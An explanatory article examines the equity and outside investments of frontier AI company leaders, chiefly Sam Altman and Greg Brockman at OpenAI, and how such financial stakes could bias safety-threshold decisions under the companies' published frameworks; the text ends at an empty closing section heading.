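# What the Leaders of Frontier AI Companies Own, and Whether It Affects Their Safety Decisions

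## What is an equity stake, and how could it affect a safety decision?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known, and each has published rules for managing the severe risks its models might pose. People inside the companies apply those rules, and many of their leaders also own part of the business that would earn money from releasing a model. Leaders' holdings range from no direct equity to many billions of dollars.

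Lawyers would call this a conflict of interest. The term describes a person's position and doesn't imply wrongdoing. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict in any case involving that company, even if the shares make no difference to the verdict. To see whether ownership might affect safety decisions at AI companies, one needs to know what their leaders own and which decisions they make.

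### Stock, options and valuations

An equity stake is a share of a company's ownership, held as stock or as a right to receive stock. Someone with 20 million of a company's one billion shares owns 2% of it. A person holds a direct stake in their own name or trust. They have an indirect stake if they own part of a fund or another company that owns the stock.

Companies often pay their leaders in rights to stock. A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. If that price is $400 and the shares now sell for $500, using the option brings a profit of $100 a share. A 20% rise in the share price, to $600, doubles the profit. A 20% fall wipes it out, but the holder loses nothing more if the price keeps falling, so options reward a gamble more than plain stock does. A restricted stock unit is a promise of stock, usually once the employee has stayed for some years and sometimes once the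 company has reached a target. It behaves much more like a share, and keeps some value as long as the share does.

A valuation is the price put on the whole company. For a listed company, it is the market price of a share times the number of shares, and it changes every trading day. A private company has no market price, so people multiply the price per share in the latest funding round by the total number of shares. The count is usually "fully diluted", meaning it includes every share that would exist if all options, stock awards and convertible notes became stock. A private valuation therefore depends on one negotiation, which may be months old. The investors in that round may also have bought protections that ordinary shares lack, such as a first claim on the money if someone buys the company. Newspaper figures for a founder's fortune are normally paper wealth, meaning the value of the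 holdings at the current price, before any sale, tax or gift.

A share normally carries a vote as well as a claim on the company's value, but companies can separate the two. A person's economic interest is the fraction of the value they would receive, and their voting control is the fraction of the votes they cast. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, owning 2% of the stock gives the founder about 17% of the votes.

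OpenAI also separates money from control, since the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business but owns only part of it. The business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the Foundation's equity at about $130 billion after the company reorganised in October 2025. The Foundation is also due more stock when the company's valuation reaches a set milestone. Taylor noted that the Foundation's stake will be worth more the more the company succeeds, so even a charity in charge of an AI company has a financial interest in how well the company does.

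### A founder with 2%

Suppose a private AI company is worth $500 billion and has a billion shares, each worth $500. One founder holds 20 million shares, for which she paid almost nothing. The table shows what happens to her stake as the valuation rises, the company sells new shares, and she sells some of her own.

| Event | Shares in existence | Price per share | Founder's shares | Founder's percentage | Her paper wealth |
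|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 million | $500 | 20 million | 2.00% | $10 billion |
| Valuation rises 20% | 1,000 million | $600 | 20 million | 2.00% | $12 billion |
| Company sells 100 million new shares at $600 | 1,100 million | $600 | 20 million | 1.82% | $12 billion |
| Founder sells 5 million shares | 1,100 million | $600 | 15 million | 1.36% | $9 billion, plus cash |

The 20% rise makes her $2 billion richer on paper. Each 1% rise or fall from the starting price changes the value of her stake by $100 million.

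The new shares dilute her: she owns a smaller percentage than before. They don't make her poorer, because the buyers pay $60 billion into the company, which is now worth $660 billion. It would be different if the company gave the same 100 million shares to its staff as pay. No cash would come in, the $600 billion would spread over more shares, and her stake would drop to about $10.9 billion. (In practice, investors expect some of this, which is why they count shares on a fully diluted basis.)

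When she sells a quarter of her stock, she receives $3 billion. If tax takes 35% of the gain, she pays $1.05 billion and keeps $1.95 billion in cash, along with her remaining $9 billion of stock. The 35% is illustrative, since the real rate depends on where she lives and how long she has held the shares. She probably couldn't sell everything at $600, because private companies tend to restrict who may buy their stock and when, and a founder who sells out completely frightens other buyers. Even if she could, she would end up with $7.8 billion after tax, compared with the $12 billion that a rich list would show.

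Suppose she has to decide whether to release a new model. Some test results are worrying, and three more months of work would show whether the concern is justified. Investors would respond to that delay by valuing the company at 5% less than its original $500 billion, so waiting would cost her $500 million on paper. An engineer with $2 million of stock in the same company would lose $100,000, the same fraction of a much smaller holding. If she releases the model and it does serious harm, her shares will also fall, but only by as much as investors expect the harm to cost the company in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. The share price does not reflect losses to other people that never cost the company money.

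This is the simplest form of the financial incentive, and the amounts are large. But the amounts alone don't show whether losing half a billion dollars would sway someone who would still have nine and a half billion left.

### Who decides that a model is safe enough

Real developers face decisions like the one in the example. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have published one. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group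 on AI governance.

Most of the rules depend on capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's two. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) counts five of them, covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research, with two lower levels that act as earlier warnings.

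A threshold judgment is the decision whether a model has reached a level that triggers safeguards, or whether the safeguards suffice. Measurement alone often can't settle it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at the point where its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also meets the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. To apply that second test, someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without the automation, which nobody can observe.

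Anthropic ran into this difficulty in February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, when it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In the same announcement, it conceded that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, so the doubt did lead to some extra caution. Google likewise acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". If a financial interest affects safety decisions, the effect would probably appear in judgments like these, where two honest experts could look at the same results and disagree.

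At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards and makes recommendations. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left that committee and that Zico Kolter, a board member and Carnegie Mellon professor, would chair it (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*). The change put some distance between the chief executive and the committee, but management still made the decisions. OpenAI (2026) added a second document in May to cover new legal requirements, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

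Anthropic's policy is more specific. Under the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Approval from the board and the trust is needed only if a major part of the case for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger to what other companies' models already pose.

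Anthropic also bars external reviewers of its risk reports, and their superiors within the reviewing organisation, from having a financial interest in the company. The policy's governance rules place no matching condition on the two officers who make the determination. Such a condition would be hard to write for a company whose founders run it, but the rule for reviewers shows that Anthropic regards a financial stake as a possible threat to candour.

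Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide which risk threshold a model has reached. Either may then ask for more tests, demand further safeguards or approve deployment, although under another passage deployment requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, so the Chief AI Officer appears to make the final decision. The board has general oversight of product and regulatory compliance. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the framework in April 2026 as a stricter replacement for an earlier one.

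Google's framework is the vaguest of these about who decides. Google releases a model that has reached one of the framework's levels only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, and the single paragraph on governance names no office-holder. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and objects that the framework still depends on internal judgment, with limited accountability to anyone outside. This edition of the framework dates from April 2026, and Rijo found that it was still the newest in late September. Because the framework doesn't identify the people who decide, outsiders can't use it to find out whose holdings might affect the decision.

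xAI's current document, which took effect on 30 June 2026, sets out policies for reducing significant risks from developing, deploying and releasing models such as Grok (xAI, 2026). Elon Musk founded and runs the company, so the people who apply those policies ultimately work for him.

Competition can also give a leader a reason to release a model. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google considers the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models when it decides how much risk a release would add. A leader could accept this reasoning whether they owned no shares or had $10 billion in shares and would profit from the release, so outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether the shares affected it.

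### From wealth to decision

There are three routes by which a stake could change a threshold judgment:

1. Deliberate self-interest. The leader thinks that the model is too dangerous, or takes care not to find out, and releases it for the money.
2. Biased belief. The leader sincerely concludes that the model is safe enough, but has weighed the evidence in favour of the conclusion that pays. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and people who do it usually don't notice.
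3. The wish to keep control. The leader wants to go on steering the company and cares less about the dollars. A long delay cuts revenue, and the company may have to sell new shares to replace it. If the invented founder's shares carried ten votes each, the sale of 100 million ordinary shares would take her from about 17% of the votes to under 16%. A delay might also give the board or the investors a reason to replace her. Control can work in the other direction as well, since a founder with enough votes can refuse investors who want a faster release.

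## Does Sam Altman own any of OpenAI?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds no stock in the company in his own name. He has a small indirect interest through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. This was still true in October 2026, and no reports of a stock grant have appeared since. Owning so little is unusual for a co-founder of such a valuable company, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, does hold a large stake.

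Most of the evidence for this is Altman's own statements, because OpenAI is a private company and doesn't have to publish what its officers own. But he has said the same thing for years, including once to a jury, and nobody has produced a document that contradicts him about direct holdings.

### Why he took none in 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shares. The founders first argued about ownership in 2017, when they considered setting up a for-profit company. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's account of those talks, from his May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, then the biggest donor, wanted complete control of the new company, at least at first, and equity to match his funding. Altman told the jury he was frustrated that Musk's proposed split didn't reflect the other founders'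 work. Musk left the board in 2018.

When OpenAI launched its for-profit arm in March 2019, it announced two rules about directors' financial stakes in it (OpenAI, 2019). Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold a stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts to investors and staff.

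On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman said he had taken no equity because OpenAI's board needed a majority of disinterested directors. He also said he wished he had taken equity so that people would stop asking about it.

The rule didn't strictly require Altman to go without equity, though. The board had eight members, so three of them could hold stakes. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were the only employees on the board, and all three could have taken equity as long as none of the five outsiders had any. One outsider, Reid Hoffman, had a charitable foundation that was an investor. If OpenAI counted that as a stake, only two of the employees could have held equity.

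The second rule gave Altman another reason not to take a stake, whether or not he thought of it at the time. By not taking one, he kept a vote he would otherwise have lost on decisions where money and the mission conflicted.

The equity on offer in 2019 was also less valuable than ordinary stock. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

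### What he told the Senate

Altman's best-known statement on the subject comes from a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said, "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He also said he did the job because he loved it.

Altman's remark about health insurance was close to the truth by the standards of his industry. According to OpenAI's tax filings, he was paid about $73,500 for 2022 and $76,000 for 2023. A salary that low can't give him much reason to favour one decision over another.

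A month after the hearing, Altman gave a fuller explanation at a Bloomberg conference. He said he already had "enough money" and was motivated by other, "selfish" benefits (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*). By his own account, then, he did benefit from his work, but not through stock.

Altman's statement "I have no equity in OpenAI" was accurate about his direct holdings but left out an indirect one. He disclosed it in December 2024, when he told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had a sliver of equity through an old Y Combinator fund. He said he had also once had some through a fund run by Sequoia, a venture capital firm, but had sold it. He confirmed the Y Combinator interest at the 2026 trial.

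Nobody has published the size of that interest. Altman calls it tiny, and it may well be, but even a tiny fraction of a company as large as OpenAI can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a fund owned 0.1% of OpenAI and Altman owned 1% of the fund. His 0.001% share of OpenAI would be worth about $8.5 million at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. That sum probably wouldn't matter to Altman, who was already rich when he co-founded OpenAI. The omission matters more because it affects how far readers can rely on his short answers than because of what he stood to gain.

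He also told the jury that he had donated $3.75 million to the nonprofit at the start and then given employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. Bloomberg doesn't say which company the interests were in. If he gave them away before 2019, they can hardly have been shares in OpenAI, because none existed yet.

### The 7% that he didn't receive

In September 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake for Altman as part of a plan to restructure as a for-profit business. OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of about $150 billion, so the stake would have been worth about $10.5 billion.

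Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, confirmed to reporters that the board had discussed whether giving Altman equity would be good for the company and its mission, but said it had discussed no specific figures and made no decisions. According to CNBC, Altman denied at a staff meeting the next day that there were plans to give him a "giant equity stake" and called the reports untrue.

These accounts are more compatible than they first appear, since advisers or investors could have discussed 7% without the board ever considering a number. It seems safe to say that the board discussed equity for Altman in 2024, and that the 7% figure comes from anonymous sources whom the two people best placed to know both contradicted.

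At the same meeting, Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that investors had raised concerns about his lack of equity. Such concerns are common. Investors who put billions into a company expect its chief executive to work to make it more valuable, and they like that person to gain and lose alongside them. A chief executive with no shares might leave, lose interest, or put more effort into other businesses that he does own.

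The table shows what 7% of OpenAI would have been worth at different times. The stake is hypothetical throughout, and the figures ignore dilution.

| Date | Valuation of OpenAI | Hypothetical 7% stake |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $27 billion | $1.9 billion |
| September 2024 (under discussion) | $150 billion | $10.5 billion |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $35 billion |
| End of 2025 | about $539 billion | about $37.7 billion |
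| March 2026 | $852 billion | $59.6 billion |

The last valuation comes from a funding round that closed in March 2026 and includes the $122 billion that investors put in. Musk used a similar figure when he told the jury that OpenAI had become an "$800 billion for-profit company" (quoted in Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). Each additional $100 billion in valuation adds $7 billion to the stake.

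Dilution would have noticeably reduced this amount. New investors in the March round received about 14% of the company, so a 7% stake just before the round would have become 6%, worth about $51 billion. A stake granted in 2024 would have shrunk in earlier rounds too. Even so, not having a stake has probably cost Altman tens of billions of dollars on paper.

### Who received stock in 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, and Altman received no equity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

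The restructuring also replaced the old capped interests with ordinary stock, which has no cap on returns. If the board gave Altman equity now, he could gain more from extreme growth than he could have under the 2019 terms.

Besides its 26% stake, the Foundation received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares in future at a set price. The Foundation will get these shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it will get more of them the further the price is above the set level at that point. OpenAI doesn't state how many shares the warrant covers, but its description fits a common design in which the holder pays no cash and receives the profit in stock. For example, if such a warrant covers 100 shares at a set price of $100 and the share price reaches $200, the profit is $10,000, which the holder receives as 50 shares. At $400, the profit is $30,000,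 or 75 shares.

OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it issued the warrant, so a tenfold rise would imply a valuation of at least $5 trillion, and more if the company issues new shares along the way. That sounds remote, yet the right is already valuable. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025. The filing listed $140.2 billion of equity and a further $26.8 billion in rights to shares, which are presumably the warrant. (If the Foundation still owned 26% at that date, the equity figure implies the $539 billion valuation in the table.)

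This matters for safety because the Foundation is meant to be the check on the company. It appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California also left it with a veto over new model releases. But the Foundation owns more than a quarter of the company, so it has a financial interest in the releases it can block.

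The sums are large compared with what the Foundation spends. A 5% fall in OpenAI's valuation at the end of 2025 would have reduced the value of the Foundation's equity by about $7 billion. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants that year. The $7 billion is also more than a quarter of the $25 billion that Taylor announced as an initial commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

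The directors don't own the Foundation's assets and can't spend them on themselves, so their incentive is weaker than if they had a personal stake of the same size. But a director who cares about curing diseases has an honourable reason to want the stock to go up, and people may give in more easily to a reason they're proud of. Altman also sits on the Foundation's board, alongside ten directors whom OpenAI describes as independent.

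Like a stock option, the warrant makes gambles on extreme growth more attractive. But its 15-year term reduces the incentive to rush, since delaying one model by three months should make little difference to the share price in 2040, while a disaster that wrecked the company would make the warrant worthless. Ordinary stock seems more likely than the warrant to create pressure to release a model sooner.

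OpenAI may create the same problem for a second overseer, the US government. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported in July that the company was in early talks about a public ownership deal. Altman has argued that giving the public a financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI. At the March valuation, 5% would be worth $42.6 billion. If the government held that stake, it would gain when OpenAI did well while also deciding how strictly to regulate the company.

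### Altman's second thoughts

In an interview that *Vanity Fair* published on 5 October 2026, Altman again said that he had no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through Y Combinator. He called the decision to go without stock a mistake, because most people don't think about the world that way. He said that not having equity had become, "weirdly, this big trust-destroying thing". *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) summarises the interview.

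Altman said he used to be very motivated by money and still liked nice things, but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true". He called the job the most interesting and impactful in the world, and said he wanted to leave a mark.

He also promised that after any stock listing OpenAI would put its mission ahead of its share price, even if the price fell a lot. A chief executive without shares has less to lose by making that promise than one with $50 billion of them, which is roughly the argument for not giving him any.

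### Does having no equity remove the conflict?

Having no direct equity removes the largest and most obvious part of Altman's financial stake in OpenAI. If a delay cut OpenAI's valuation by 5% from its March level, someone with 7% of the company would lose about $3 billion on paper. Altman would lose only the drop in value of his Y Combinator interest. Anyone who thinks financial stakes distort safety decisions ought to count this in OpenAI's favour, since few people in Altman's position have turned down so much.

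But he may still expect to receive stock one day. The board has discussed it, investors have asked for it, and Altman now says he regrets not having it. To illustrate with made-up odds, suppose he thought he had a one in ten chance of receiving 7% of the company. At the March valuation, the expected value of that stake would be about $6 billion, and a lasting 5% fall in OpenAI's value would reduce it by $300 million. Someone who hopes for a grant therefore already has a reason to care about the company's value, though a weaker one than an owner has.

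Altman also depends on people who do own stock, so their financial interests may influence him even though he has no equity himself. OpenAI's board removed him as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned five days later after employees protested. He had no shares to vote, so he needed the support of others. Employees and investors have a great deal of money at stake in the company's growth, and he would have to persuade them or the Foundation if he wanted to delay a release.

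Altman could also benefit from OpenAI indirectly. Weiss (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that caps on profit often fail when equity holders have strategic goals or "can benefit through indirect channels". Holding no equity amounts to a cap of zero, so the same objection seems to apply. Altman has investments in other companies, some of which could gain from OpenAI's success. Leading the company also gives him influence and a place in history, which could suffer if a rival released a better model first.

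The investors would argue that if Altman's rewards lie elsewhere, he should have OpenAI stock to bring his interests back to the company. That is a reasonable argument about loyalty and effort, but a simple calculation shows that it is much weaker as an argument about safety.

Suppose that releasing a model now carries some risk of a disaster that would halve OpenAI's value, and that delaying it would eliminate the risk but reduce the company's value by 5%. A person with 7% of OpenAI at the March valuation would lose $3 billion from the delay or $30 billion from the disaster. If she cares only about her average financial result, she should release the model whenever the chance of disaster is below 10%, because a 10% chance of losing $30 billion is an average loss of $3 billion.

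The 10% threshold doesn't depend on how much stock she has, because with a hundredth as many shares, both losses would be a hundredth as large. A bigger stake only gives her more reason to act on it. 10% would be a terrible standard for everyone else, who could lose far more than the share price reflects. Equity does give a leader some reason to avoid disasters that a person without shares lacks, and it would favour caution if the risk were above 10%, but it sets the acceptable risk according to what shareholders would lose.

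The investors are probably right that stock would tie Altman more closely to OpenAI, but that is a poor reason to expect better safety decisions from him. Having no stock is better for those decisions, provided that his outside interests aren't large enough to harm them just as much.

His complaint about trust is harder to dismiss. People know roughly what a chief executive with 7% of a company wants, and they can discount her claims about its products accordingly. They have to guess at Altman's motives, which leaves room for suspicion. But it is hard to tell how much of the distrust comes from his lack of equity. He told the Senate that he had none without mentioning his Y Combinator interest, and former directors testified at the trial that they had removed him over his honesty and candour. Accepting shares now would clarify his motives, but it would also give him a financial incentive,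 worth billions of dollars, to want a higher valuation. Publishing a full list of what he owns would do much to clarify them without adding that incentive.

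## What else do OpenAI's leaders own that its success makes more valuable?

Altman has almost no stake in OpenAI, but he has large stakes in companies that do business with it. On 12 May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a partial list of Altman's holdings, covering nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. These holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026).

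Most of the money was in Altman's $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, which is trying to build the first fusion power plant. He also had $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on drugs against ageing. His stake in Cerebras, a chip maker, was worth only $3.2 million. The other companies were Lattice (software for managing staff), Humane (AI devices), Software Applications (AI software) and Formation Bio (drug development with AI). Reddit appears to have been the ninth, though Altman had sold his shares in it by the valuation date.

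The document covered only companies that had already dealt with OpenAI. Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. He has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a credit line at JPMorgan and used the money to invest more. Borrowing against shares gives an owner a reason to care about their price even if he never plans to sell, because lenders can usually demand more collateral when the price falls.

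### Helion

Altman became Helion's chair in 2015 and invested $375 million in it in 2021. According to GeekWire, he confirmed in court that he owns roughly a third of the company. The figure in the exhibit is about 30% of $5.4 billion, the valuation Helion announced in January 2025 (Helion, 2025).

Helion has no revenue, and OpenAI has never received any power from it. The companies signed their first agreement in 2024, which Altman described as a chance to buy power later. They made a second in March 2026, the month he left Helion's board. OpenAI now has the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reported that the deal under discussion in March would guarantee OpenAI 12.5% of Helion's output. If 50 gigawatts is 12.5% of the total, Helion would have to reach 400 gigawatts by 2035, nearly a third of the current capacity of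 all US power stations.

Altman had also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, in a funding round that would have valued the company at around $35 billion. His own stake would have been worth roughly $10 billion on paper, about as much as the 7% of OpenAI he was rumoured to be getting in 2024. Staff who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology would work. Some stayed out of the internal channel set up to discuss it because they feared their messages would become evidence in a lawsuit. OpenAI declined to invest.

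Helion has nevertheless cited the power agreement when talking to prospective investors. In June 2026 it raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round*). Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese-language commentary that drew on American press reports, put Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more after that round. This is plausible, since 30% of the new valuation would be about $4.6 billion. It's hard to say how much of the rise in Helion's valuation is due to OpenAI, because demand for electricity was growing anyway and investors may have become more hopeful about fusion.

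Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies made the 2024 agreement, and that he didn't sign it. When Molo asked what recusal meant, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That left him free to be involved in many other ways. He had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. He also acknowledged that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes to securing energy and computing power, work he was already doing while he chaired Helion.

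OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, told the court that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests (quoted in Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, a repost of a *Wall Street Journal* article). If so, the present board could take his interest in Helion into account when weighing his advice about the company. The directors who removed him in 2023 had complained that they knew too little about his investments to do this. The next board set up an audit committee and stricter conflict rules, but OpenAI has never published the details.

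### Reddit and Cerebras

OpenAI agreed to a content partnership with Reddit in May 2024, which Molo valued at $200 million. Altman's Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public earlier that year. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations.

Altman replied that the board had kept the right to approve any final terms and that other people were in the room with him. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". He also said that the deal came out of mediation, under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it.

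Altman negotiated the deal for OpenAI and left its approval to the board, which is less than "recusal" usually means. OpenAI wanted to pay as little as possible, but Altman owned a large block of Reddit, whose shareholders wanted it to pay more. The board could have rejected an outrageous price, but it would have struggled to tell whether another negotiator could have got the same data for $180 million. This doesn't show that Altman gave anything away. He may have been the best person for the job, and OpenAI did need a settlement.

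The case against Altman is weaker for Cerebras. OpenAI's computing deal with the company is worth $10 billion, but Altman's stake was worth $3.2 million. According to the Wallstreetcn commentary, the stake rose more than sixfold over the next six months, which would make it worth about $20 million, or half a percent of what he has in Helion. Altman testified in general terms that he recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in. Even if he hadn't, a gain of that size would hardly matter to someone with billions.

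### From a power contract to a safety decision

Molo argued that Altman engaged in self-dealing by using OpenAI to make his own investments more valuable. If he did, that would have hurt OpenAI's owners, including its charity. Investments in power and chip companies also matter for safety, because these companies sell more to OpenAI the faster it builds, so their owners could lose money if it slowed down.

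In June 2015, Altman suggested to Musk that researchers at their planned AI lab, which became OpenAI, should receive shares in Y Combinator so that their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build, which should eliminate some of the conflict". The email appears in techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a copy of The Verge's list of trial exhibits. In November, Musk objected that such stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". Altman's own start-up portfolio closely resembles the arrangement he proposed for the researchers. It was sensible while OpenAI did no business with the start-ups, but once OpenAI began signing contracts with them, his wealth was no longer independent of what OpenAI built.

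The connection is still indirect. Suppose OpenAI decided to stop training larger models until it understood some new danger. It would need less computing power than planned, and therefore less electricity. Helion might then expect fewer sales, investors might pay less for its shares, and Altman would be poorer. But Helion could sell the electricity to someone else, and its first commercial plant is due to supply Microsoft from 2028. Helion's value surely depends more on whether fusion works at all than on OpenAI's schedule.

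A three-month delay to one model should barely affect demand for fusion power in the 2030s. Even if it took 1% off Helion's valuation, Altman would lose only about $41 million, based on the $4.1 billion estimate of his stake. A delay could have cost him $3 billion if he had received 7% of OpenAI. But if an industry-wide pause lasting several years halved Helion's valuation, he would lose about $2 billion. His holdings therefore seem more likely to affect his views on the overall pace of building, or on laws that would limit it, than his judgment about a particular release.

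Stripe and Retro depend even less on that pace. Stripe handles payments for all kinds of businesses, and Retro probably gains more from better models than from any particular release date.

OpenAI's bills may put more pressure on its safety decisions than Altman's investments do. The Wallstreetcn commentary cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had committed to buying $665 billion of chips, energy and data-centre capacity. The Cerebras deal would be about 1.5% of that, so most of the money presumably goes to companies in which Altman has no known stake. But regardless of what Altman owns, OpenAI has to pay its suppliers even if it delays the models that were supposed to earn the money.

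Altman may also simply prefer to move fast. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, told Fortune (2026) that one question Altman asks him is "How do we move faster?" An investor who pushes a fusion company this way might well push an AI company the same way, even if he owned none of its suppliers.

Recusal does little to address these incentives. It can work for a contract, because the board can see who owns the company on the other side. When OpenAI decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, there is no company on the other side, and nobody would think of asking Altman to recuse himself because of his stake in Helion. Selling the stake would remove the incentive, though it would be hard to find a buyer for about 30% of a private company with no revenue.

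### Greg Brockman's $30 billion

Brockman's financial interest is much more direct. He testified on 4 May 2026 that he held nearly $30 billion of OpenAI stock, an amount he had never disclosed. He had put none of his own money into the company, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). At OpenAI's March valuation, his stake is about 3.5% of the company. A delay that cut the valuation by 5% would cost him about $1.5 billion on paper, many times what Altman could expect to lose through Helion.

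Musk's lawyers used Brockman's private notes to argue that he had wanted this kind of money from early on. In September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted the entry when she sent the case to trial in January 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘He wanted to be CEO’*). Also in September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an ownership split that would have given Brockman 11.01% of the new company. That stake would have been worth $1 billion at a company valuation of about $9 billion, and OpenAI's valuation is now more than ninety times that.

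People have little reason to flatter themselves in a private journal, so the entry is decent evidence that Brockman was thinking about getting rich. It doesn't show that money determined what he did. In the same month, he and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they were "happy to give up on the equity, personal control, make ourselves easily firable" to work with him. They were negotiating and may have overstated their willingness, but the letter makes it harder to conclude from one line in the journal that money was his only motive. The entry is also nine years old and doesn't show how he would weigh a dangerous test result today.

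Brockman also has financial ties to Altman. In 2017 Altman gave him a share, then worth $10 million, of the Altman family office, which manages the family's investments. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, warned Musk in an email that "Greg is going to have a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that" (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*, 2026). Brockman also owns shares in Helion and Cerebras, and he held the Cerebras shares at times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company.

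The family-office share might make Brockman less willing to disagree with Altman. If Altman wanted to release a model and Brockman had doubts, Brockman would be arguing against someone who had given him a valuable gift and still managed part of his money. But Brockman's $30 billion in OpenAI stock gives him a far larger reason than the $10 million share to agree with Altman whenever Altman's plan would raise the company's value.

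### The verdict and the inquiries

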